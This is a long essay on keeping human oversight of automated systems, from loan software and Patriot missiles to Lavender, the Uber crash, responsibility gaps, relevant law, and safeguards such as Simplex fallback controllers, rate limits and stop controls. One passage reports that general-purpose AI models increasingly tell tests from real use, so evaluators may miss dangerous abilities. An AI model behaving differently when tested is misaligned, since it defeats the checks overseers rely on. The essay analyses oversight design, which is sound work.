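| Role design | Her bonus does not depend on how many loans she approves |

Nobody has shown how well these remedies work together. Some would use up much of the time that automation saves, especially if the officer has to decide every application herself first. The paper acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance. Reviewers may also learn to satisfy the measure. For example, an officer who knows that the bank counts her disagreements with the software can disagree more often without thinking any harder.

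### Patriot crews and Lavender

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence.

The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft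 as its path changed if the soldiers had waited. The soldiers had formal authority to decide whether to fire, but they had almost no independent evidence on which to base that decision. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach makes sense during a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. Even if the computer mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, there would be two false alarms for every five real ones.

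More trust in the machine would have helped in another case. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, but that the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. Training people to distrust machines would therefore prevent one kind of fatal mistake but cause another.

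The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system, is about whether people reviewed its output at all. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Longreads (2024) quotes his account, in which an intelligence source said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the reported error rate as 10 percent.

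If these figures are right, checking 30,000 names would take about 167 hours, and 3,000 of the names would be wrong. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to the fighting. Adding reviewers could not fix this unless each also looked at different evidence.

The Israeli army denied the report, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024). The Conversation quotes the army as saying that analysts must conduct "independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The same article cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every AI-generated target. The army also described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) replies that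 collecting data is not analysis, so what matters is how people vetted the names afterwards.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim about checks lasting seconds was probably wrong. They think the way Lavender was used reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the analysts may have followed their instructions carefully and still approved many mistaken targets, because the commanders had set the standard too low. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. Neither a rule requiring independent examination nor a few anonymous sources can establish how most analysts worked. Records of how long each approval took and what evidence supported it would settle much of the dispute.

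### When review works

Reviewers need enough time to form an independent judgement. Bainbridge notes that operators taking over a manually controlled plant might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time. If a failure develops within seconds, the safeguard has to be automatic.

Human reviewers also need information beyond the machine's conclusion. When someone sued over a debt never responds, a court can rule for the creditor by default, so there may be nobody to point out errors in the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether claims met the legal requirements with help from an AI that supplied citations. Their accuracy rose by about five percentage points, and the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than a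 quarter. They made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance of the debt. The citations gave them something to check, which a doctor in Utah doesn't have if she sees only what the chatbot collected.

A reviewer with good evidence still needs the authority to act on it. She must be able to stop the process without asking the person whose targets depend on it continuing, and without losing pay for being slow. It also helps if stopping the process does little harm when she is wrong. For example, mistakenly sending a loan to a colleague for a second review does less damage than mistakenly refusing it.

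Operators have to practice as part of the job. Bainbridge suggested having them control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators should learn general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience with faults.

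Human review also requires errors to be frequent enough that people keep looking for them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who handles 20 cases an hour will see an error once every 50 hours on average, which is longer than a normal working week.

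Planted errors can make up the difference. If one case in 50 contains a deliberate mistake, the reviewer will see one every two and a half hours. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, then tell the screener that the weapon was not real. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the rate of computer failures would make operators distrust the system. Telling reviewers promptly which errors were planted should reduce that problem, though none of this will help a reviewer who never had time to look.

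Bainbridge argued that a plant must have a reliable automatic response to failures too fast for a human to handle, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

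## Who is responsible when no person makes the individual decision?

A loan officer who signs whatever the software recommends may not improve the decisions, but an applicant who gets an absurd refusal at least knows whom to blame. If the bank removes the officer, the software refuses the applicant by itself, and it cannot apologise or pay damages. The programmers have never heard of him, and the managers who bought the software didn't know it would turn him down. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible.

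*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) cites a European Commission report on driverless cars that distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap. After a crash, there may be nobody to explain publicly what happened, nobody who deserves blame, or nobody to pay compensation. Before a crash, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it. One of these gaps can exist without the others; for example, an insurer can pay for a crash that was nobody's fault.

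### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for the things they use. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Everyone knows what a candle should do, and this shared understanding works like an operating manual. It lets the user predict and therefore control the candle's behaviour, which makes him responsible for it. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

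Learning machines don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn the building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The lifts are not broken. Their manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation, and the building's owner knew even less. A machine that learns by trial must sometimes try things that turn out badly, so such errors are part of its normal operation. Luo and colleagues' cooling program makes some of its decisions by trial and error.

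Matthias argues that human supervision does not solve the problem, because organisations often use these machines where people lack the knowledge to check them or cannot keep up with them. For example, if a program looks for lung cancer in a village without a pathologist, nobody there can check its diagnoses.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If the programmers warned the army that it might choose the wrong targets, or if it has since learned from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not control its choice of target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless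 it could suffer. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is independent enough that his commander doesn't fully control him, but not mature enough to be responsible for what he does.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody who designs, operates or commands a fully autonomous system has enough control over its particular acts, or enough foresight of them.
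3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm that such an act causes.

Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines, and that morality and the law will therefore have to change. Sparrow argues that killing in war is permissible only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths, because otherwise an army treats its enemies "like vermin". An army could still punish the commander for what an autonomous weapon does, but that would be unfair to him. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

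Sparrow's argument concerns an imagined aircraft with something like beliefs and values of its own. He accepts that existing weapons are like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible even if a shell lands in the wrong place. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), likewise holds that only autonomy resembling free will creates a responsibility gap. The Harpy has no such autonomy, so on this reasoning whoever launches one is responsible for what it hits. Matthias's argument matters more for special-purpose systems because it rests on unpredictability, and a lift can be unpredictable without having values.

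### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses one applicant in 1,000 and handles 200,000 applications a year. The head of lending can't know which applicants it will wrongly refuse, but she knows there will be about 200 of them, and she could spare them all by not using the software. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote, because they don't rule out an error in any particular case. But people often hold one another responsible for risks without knowing who will be harmed, as when a brewery skips its safety checks and poisons a customer.

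The same reply works for control. A commander arguably controls an outcome if it would happen whenever he gave the order and would not happen if he withheld it, even if he doesn't guide the weapon. If a drone reliably attacks any lorry on a certain road, the commander who sends it there controls whether lorries on that road come under attack. He has less control over a freak accident, because the same order would usually cause no such harm. He controls only the risk of such an accident, and whether he deserves blame depends on whether that risk was reasonable.

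Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) similarly argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps, because either nobody is to blame for a harm or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They are more worried about machines that expose people to an unacceptable level of risk.

This is the best answer to the claim that nobody has enough control or foresight, but it changes what somebody is responsible for. The head of lending is responsible for running software that wrongly refuses 200 people a year, not for refusing a particular man. If the error rate is reasonable and she has arranged a good way to appeal, she may deserve no blame. The man still has a claim to a corrected decision, and perhaps to compensation, even if nobody is to blame.

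Danaher doubts that people who delegate a decision keep all the responsibility for it. When two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator, they are responsible for choosing her but not for her ruling. The comparison is weak for machines because the arbitrator, unlike a machine, can be held responsible for her own ruling.

Responsibility may also be spread over many people, as it was at Knight Capital. The SEC fined the firm $12 million and charged no individual. Not charging anyone may well have been fair, since no single mistake was outrageous, but a fine on a firm falls mainly on its shareholders.

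In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility for the machines in advance, even for acts she has no other connection to. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would reduce the unfairness that worries Sparrow, because the person blamed would have agreed to take the blame. But she should also have the power to stop the machines. A junior officer who has to sign to keep her job hasn't really agreed, and her signature mostly protects the people above her.

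### Are the gaps new, and are they bad?

People routinely hold one another responsible despite incomplete knowledge and control. *Find the Gap* argues that if these limits ruled out responsibility, we couldn't make sense of responsibility among humans either. For example, a minister doesn't know what each official in her department is doing, but may still have to answer for it.

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, as Danaher summarises it, that if we can trace a harm to some human, there is no gap, and if we cannot, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible. The logic is sound, but a gap was supposed to be a harm that we cannot trace to anyone, and calling the demand mistaken doesn't make such harms any rarer.

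Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can occur but thinks we "need not be too concerned about them", because they arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. This is mostly a dispute about words. The lost Mars vehicle leaves a gap too, and hardly anyone minds. Champagne's better argument is that people cause more harm when they face fewer consequences for it. But those consequences need not include blame. How much a gap matters therefore depends partly on the law, because a firm that must pay for every injury its machines cause has a reason to make them safer, even if nobody at the firm did anything wrong.

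Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 50 and 80, can give it to only one of them, and may feel guilty for years whichever she chooses. A machine could make the choice without distress. Danaher thinks it is worth sparing the doctor in this way, but that it works only if we don't then blame her for the machine's choice. He limits the argument to tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important, and to machines that are reliable and take the competing values into account. He suggests a social insurance fund for unexpected harm.

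He also discusses the risk that an organisation will call a choice tragic to escape blame for it. Wrongly refusing a loan isn't a tragic choice, and neither was charging people for debts they did not owe. Even for the ventilator, somebody has to decide how much weight the machine should give to age. Danaher suggests that we might sometimes prefer an opaque system because it hides such trade-offs. This would spare the doctor, but it would also hide the reason for the decision from the patient's family, who may want to know whether he died because he was 80.

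### Meaningful human control

Adding a human to the loop doesn't settle who is responsible. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement, and that its meaning depends on where one draws the loop. He wants the defence department to instead require "meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets. He argues that the department already does so in practice, though disjointedly.

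In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more exactly through two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve each action. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

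In this example, a nurse who recently moved from abroad has a steady salary but no local credit history, so the bank's software gives her a low score. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and her salary is good evidence that she will. The table applies the two conditions to her application, with and without a loan officer.

| Version of the loop | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The officer sees her payslips and has time and authority to approve the loan | Met: the salary can change the result | Met, if the officer knows what the score leaves out |
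| The officer sees only the score | Not met | Not met: the officer doesn't understand the score, and her managers regard her as the safeguard |
| The bank removes the officer and changes nothing else | Not met | Not met, unless a manager understands the score and accepts responsibility |
| The bank removes the officer, the software also uses payslips, and the head of lending has studied its errors and accepts responsibility | Met | Met |

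The bank loses control when it removes a well-informed officer, but almost none if the officer saw only the score. It can also regain control without bringing anyone back, by giving the software better information and making one of the bank's managers clearly responsible.

Both conditions can be met to different degrees, so somebody has to decide how much control is meaningful. Somebody also has to decide whose reasons are relevant. Robodebt's software responded well to its owners' wish for savings, but not to the legal and moral reasons against charging people money they didn't owe. A bank could similarly satisfy its own reasons for lending while ignoring an applicant's interest in fair treatment.

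### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the operators and pilots received much of the criticism.

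On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself at about 43 miles per hour, with a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres from her, and a car travelling at that speed can brake to a stop in about 30 metres.

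The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second before reacting. Uber had added this delay to prevent emergency braking after false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the test driver to intervene.

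Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. Prosecutors said she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, weak supervision of test drivers and failure to guard against their growing inattention. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car some months before the crash.

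Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

Vasquez shares responsibility for Herzberg's death. Her job was to watch the road, and if she had done it, she would probably have seen Herzberg in time. But Uber's engineers and managers made the choices that left the car dependent on her to brake, and they should have expected a person with so little to do to stop paying attention. Vasquez made the last of many mistakes, and she was the only person charged with a crime.

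A company that runs a driverless car has no driver to blame when the car harms someone. When a Cruise taxi dragged a woman in San Francisco in 2023, attention turned immediately to the company. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for its false report to the regulator, not for the dragging. Removing the human decision-maker may therefore direct blame towards the organisation, but it can also leave the harm itself unpunished.

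### What the law covers in late 2026

The law separates compensation from punishment more clearly than the philosophical debate does. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rules | Who pays? | Who faces punishment? | What remains uncovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's law on self-driving vehicles | The vehicle's insurer, at first | The company responsible for the driving, and managers involved in misleading the regulator | Most fatal driving errors, as crimes |
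| The EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Usually the manufacturer | Nobody | Purely financial losses |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | The organisation that broke the rule | The same organisation, through fines | Bad decisions after genuine human review |
| Command responsibility in war | The state, in principle | Commanders who fail to control their subordinates' crimes | Careless use of a machine that commits no crime itself |

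Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to blank-check responsibility, except that a company accepts the responsibility instead of a person of high standing. Before the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself, a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. The government must set safety principles aimed at achieving at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. While the vehicle drives itself, a person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. Vasquez would not have had this protection, because it applies only to authorised vehicles and hers was still under test.

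The person in the driving seat loses the immunity if the vehicle signals her to take over and she does not do so in time. If the signal gives too little time for someone absorbed in a film to respond, she could become a moral crumple zone again. Her other duties, such as insuring the vehicle, remain.

A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate people injured by a self-driving vehicle without proof that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Regulators will be able to fine the company or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, and hiding safety information from them will be a crime. But an honest software mistake that kills someone would not normally lead to a criminal conviction. Prosecutors could still try a corporate manslaughter charge, which requires a gross failure in how senior managers ran the company's activities. The government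 planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027, with pilot taxi services allowed earlier under separate permits.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided that it is likely. If software like Utah's renewed a dangerous prescription in the EU, an injured patient could probably claim compensation from its maker.

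The directive also addresses Matthias's problem. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The executive on the 34th floor would still get nothing, because the directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not a lost business deal or the loss from a wrongly refused loan. Manufacturers can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

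For loans, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

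An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having a human sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency refused to give details, arguing that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could deny having decided anything, while the lender could say it didn't know how the score was calculated.

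The SCHUFA judgment matters for any loop with a nominal reviewer, because a decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if the person who signs it nearly always follows the score. The court left open how strongly a lender may rely on a score before the rule applies. In that case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time, so the court didn't have to consider a lender that departs from the score in, say, one case in five.

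In 2025 the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. This can help establish who is responsible. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* discusses the view that demanding reasons for a decision is an important way to locate responsibility for it. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks Article 22 up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An individual can claim compensation but has to show that the breach caused actual damage. Article 22 doesn't guarantee a correct decision, because an officer can review the nurse's application carefully and still refuse it for a bad reason.

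In war, a commander can be guilty of crimes he did not order. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, he is responsible if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes, such as shooting prisoners, and failed to take reasonable measures to stop or punish them. This rule fits autonomous weapons badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A drone can't commit a crime because it has no criminal intent, so the rule doesn't make a commander guilty for carelessly sending it out.

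A commander who sends a drone to attack a petrol station he knows to be civilian commits a war crime himself, whatever target the software selects when it gets there. The case is harder if he expects the drone to attack military lorries and it destroys a family's lorry instead. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness alone is unlikely to make him a war criminal, though his own army may punish him for neglecting his duty. The same is true of an artillery officer who misreads a map. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of other doctrines that might cover such cases.

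States are responsible for violations by their armed forces and owe compensation for them, whether or not anyone goes to prison. In practice, victims can rarely force a foreign state to pay. Relatives of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia can record their loss in an international register of damage in The Hague, but the register itself doesn't pay anyone.

Punishing a commander also requires evidence of what he knew. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence department institute DKI APCSS, argues that AI can make this evidence easier to get. Human decisions in battle have always been opaque, while a machine can record the information it used and the options it rejected. This is true of a system on a headquarters computer, but less so of a drone that blows itself up. An army could at least keep a copy of the software, the target profile and the commander's reasons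 before each launch.

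## What oversight remains once the human link is gone?

After a bank removes the officer from its loan decisions, its managers have to decide which applications the software may handle, how much it may lend, and what should make it stop, but nobody there asks whether a particular applicant should get a loan. The managers exercise their judgement before or after the software acts, and on thousands of applications at once. A mistake affects all of those applications, so the limits they set need closer scrutiny than any single loan used to get.

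### Before deployment

The operating envelope is the set of conditions within which a system may act by itself. The bank might let its software grant personal loans of up to $10,000 to applicants whose income it can verify, at most 500 times a day, and only while fewer than 4 percent of borrowers default. All other applications go to a person. The software can check the first three conditions before each loan. The default limit is weaker, because the bank learns the default rate only after it has lent the money.

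The right envelope depends on the use as well as the software. Tan and colleagues give the example of a slightly inaccurate program that marks students' writing. It does little harm when commenting on ungraded homework, more when grading school assignments, and most when marking a national exam that determines university admission. They also consider whether people can opt out. If a benefits office replaces its staff with a chatbot trained only on the standard language, people who speak a dialect may lose access to help they need.

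A designer can also limit what a system can do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's affordances, its means of affecting the world, from its permissions, what it is allowed to do with them. They recommend asking whether the task requires each affordance, working out every action it would make possible, and granting only the permissions the task needs. Their advice is meant for advanced general-purpose AI, but it also suits loan software. Software that reads payslips, for example, does not need to edit them. Removing an affordance is safer than forbidding its use, because a prohibition fails if the mechanism enforcing it fails.

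Testing can show how often a system makes common mistakes, but ruling out rare ones takes many cases. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent cases without one, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In general, they need about 3/*p* error-free cases to rule out an error rate of *p*. Utah's renewal software can reach its last phase after 1,250 patients, too few to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. A driverless taxi company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its cars are at least as safe as the average American driver.

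General-purpose models make testing harder still. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that these models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. A special-purpose system that relies on such a model may inherit this problem.

A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated surroundings. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) sets out a similar procedure for AI. The assessor determines how much protection the application needs, analyses the risks, sets objectives and chooses criteria for meeting them. The developer then documents measures in the data, the AI component, the surrounding system and its operation, and the assessor judges the result. The procedure covers six areas, including reliability and data protection,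 and ends with an assessment across all of them because they can conflict. Detailed logs, for example, make a loan decision easier to check but put more personal data at risk.

A safety case, like a reviewer's signature, can become a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its preparation had been full of errors and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A reader paid to look for flaws in the safety case would help, provided that she can delay the launch.

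Staged release limits the damage from whatever the tests and the argument missed, provided each stage lasts long enough for slow harms to appear. It also protects against shared failures. CrowdStrike's faulty update did so much damage because the company sent it to all its customers at once. The company has since released such updates in stages.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Once the system is running, something has to enforce the envelope at the machine's own speed. Engineers often want to use a controller that performs well but that they cannot prove safe, such as a neural network. The Simplex architecture lets them do so by adding a simple controller that they can prove safe and a decision module that chooses between the two. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical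 machines and updating controllers while a machine was running. It works in a repeated cycle:

1. The sensors send their readings to both controllers, and each computes a command.
2. The decision module checks whether the machine would remain recoverable if it carried out the complex controller's command.
3. If it would, the module passes that command to the machine. Otherwise, it passes on the simple controller's command.
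4. The simple controller keeps the machine safe until its state is stable again, and the module can then switch back.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the machine in admissible states from then on. Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling towards a barrier at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the barrier, its state is still admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable because the shuttle can't stop in time.

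The module must therefore switch before the shuttle reaches the 40-metre point. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the complex controller can accelerate by up to 3 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the shuttle could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres a second. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the module has to take over if the gap is below about 43.2 metres. A faster shuttle or less frequent checks would require a larger margin.

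*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought on this design, in which engineers focus most of the verification on the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic so that they can use an advanced controller they can't certify by current standards. This helps because proving that a braking rule works is much easier than proving that a neural network never steers into a barrier.

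The proof holds only while the simple safety controller and decision module are running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if an operating system fault crashes either one, the machine loses its protection. A false reading can also defeat the design, since both controllers and the module may rely on the same sensor. A second controller would not have made the 737 MAX's software safer if it had relied on the same broken angle-of-attack vane.

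*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies two practical difficulties with switching between controllers. It is hard to set a rule that makes enough use of the better controller without risking an accident, and a sudden switch can jolt the machine. The paper proposes gradually shifting weight from one controller's command to the other's. This makes the handover smoother, but the mixed command needs its own safety proof, because if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average of their commands leads straight into the tree.

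The greatest limitation is that many tasks have no simple controller that anyone could prove safe. Braking handles most problems on an empty road, but no equally simple rule produces a fair loan decision, so the bank has to fall back on a person or a delay. Google's cooling program has a simple fallback, but its protection relies partly on forecasts, which are weaker than a proof.

### Limits on rate, area and time

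A limit on how fast a system acts gives people time to notice that it is acting wrongly. The harm before a stop is roughly

harm = actions per second × harm per action × seconds until stopped.

If a faulty program takes 100 actions a second and each costs $50, the loss after five minutes is 100 × $50 × 300 = $1.5 million. Stopping the program after ten seconds limits the loss to $50,000. Limiting it to one-thirtieth of that rate and stopping it after five minutes has the same effect.

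| | Stopped after five minutes | Stopped after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions a second | $1,500,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 actions a second | $75,000 | $2,500 |

Knight Capital lost about $170,000 a second, so a ten-second stop would have limited its loss to roughly $1.7 million.

The time in the formula has to start at the first wrong action, not at the alarm. Even a program that acts only once a minute will act 259,200 times if nobody notices its mistakes for 180 days, and at $50 per action it will have lost about $13 million. Only better detection would reduce that figure much, because a faster stop button shortens only the time after the alarm.

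The formula also uses an average, which can hide rare disasters. If 9,999 actions in 10,000 do no harm and the other costs $500,000, the average is still $50. In ten seconds the program takes 1,000 actions, and about nine times in ten it does no damage. The rest of the time it does at least $500,000 worth, ten times what the formula predicts. The formula also treats harm as a sum that somebody could repay, so it is a poor guide to deaths or the loss of equipment that takes a year to replace. For those, even one action may be too many, and the system needs approval beforehand or a limit that makes the action impossible.

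Stock exchanges limit the movement of prices as well as the rate of orders. Since 2013, American exchanges have stopped all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. They do so again at 13 percent, and at 20 percent they close for the day. These circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The pause temporarily puts people back in the loop, so they can check whether their programs are working and decide whether they still want to sell.

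A circuit breaker can also worsen a fall in prices. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent fall and a full closure at 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. Investors who expected a closure probably hurried to sell first. The two thresholds were so close together that ordinary selling after the pause could trigger the closure.

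Limits on area and duration serve the same purpose for machines that move or wait for a target. The simplest example is the landmine, which can be built to stop working after a set time without anyone returning to the minefield. Under a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

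The same idea works for software. If the bank's permission for automatic loans expires every three months unless a manager renews it, the loans stop if the manager forgets, whereas they would continue under a permission that lasts until somebody withdraws it.

### Stop controls and fallbacks

A stop control should work even when the system it stops has failed, so it needs its own connection to the equipment. The person beside it needs the authority to use it without asking permission. The control also has to deal with actions already under way. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and an insulin pump that stops leaves its user without insulin, so the pump has to return to a preset flow.

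Operators hesitate to stop a system that has no fallback, and often they are right to. Suppose an operator sees a warning that may be false. If it is true, the faulty system will do $1.5 million of damage. If an older system can take over, stopping the current one costs $15,000, and she should stop it whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 1 percent. If stopping it shuts down the whole service and costs $450,000, she should wait until the chance exceeds 30 percent. Without a fallback, she will therefore use the same button much later, when the damage may already have happened.

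Keeping people as the fallback costs money every year. Staffing one post day and night takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours. A waterworks with two such posts needs ten people, who cost $800,000 a year at $80,000 each. If the automatic system fails once in ten years, the company pays $8 million for each intervention. That may be reasonable for a town's drinking water, but not for a loan office, which can close for a day.

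The company could spend less by giving these people other work and having them run the pumps by hand one day a month. That would take about 5 percent of their time, or $40,000 a year for all ten. It works only if enough of them can reach the pumps before the tanks run dry, and if the company keeps the manual controls. Organisations sometimes give up a manual skill before they realise they still need it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, then resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

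People also work more slowly than the system they replace. If software handles 3,000 cases an hour and the staff can handle 300, an eight-hour failure leaves 21,600 cases waiting. Somebody has to decide beforehand which cases go first, or the staff will have to decide during the failure, when they are busiest.

### After the system has acted
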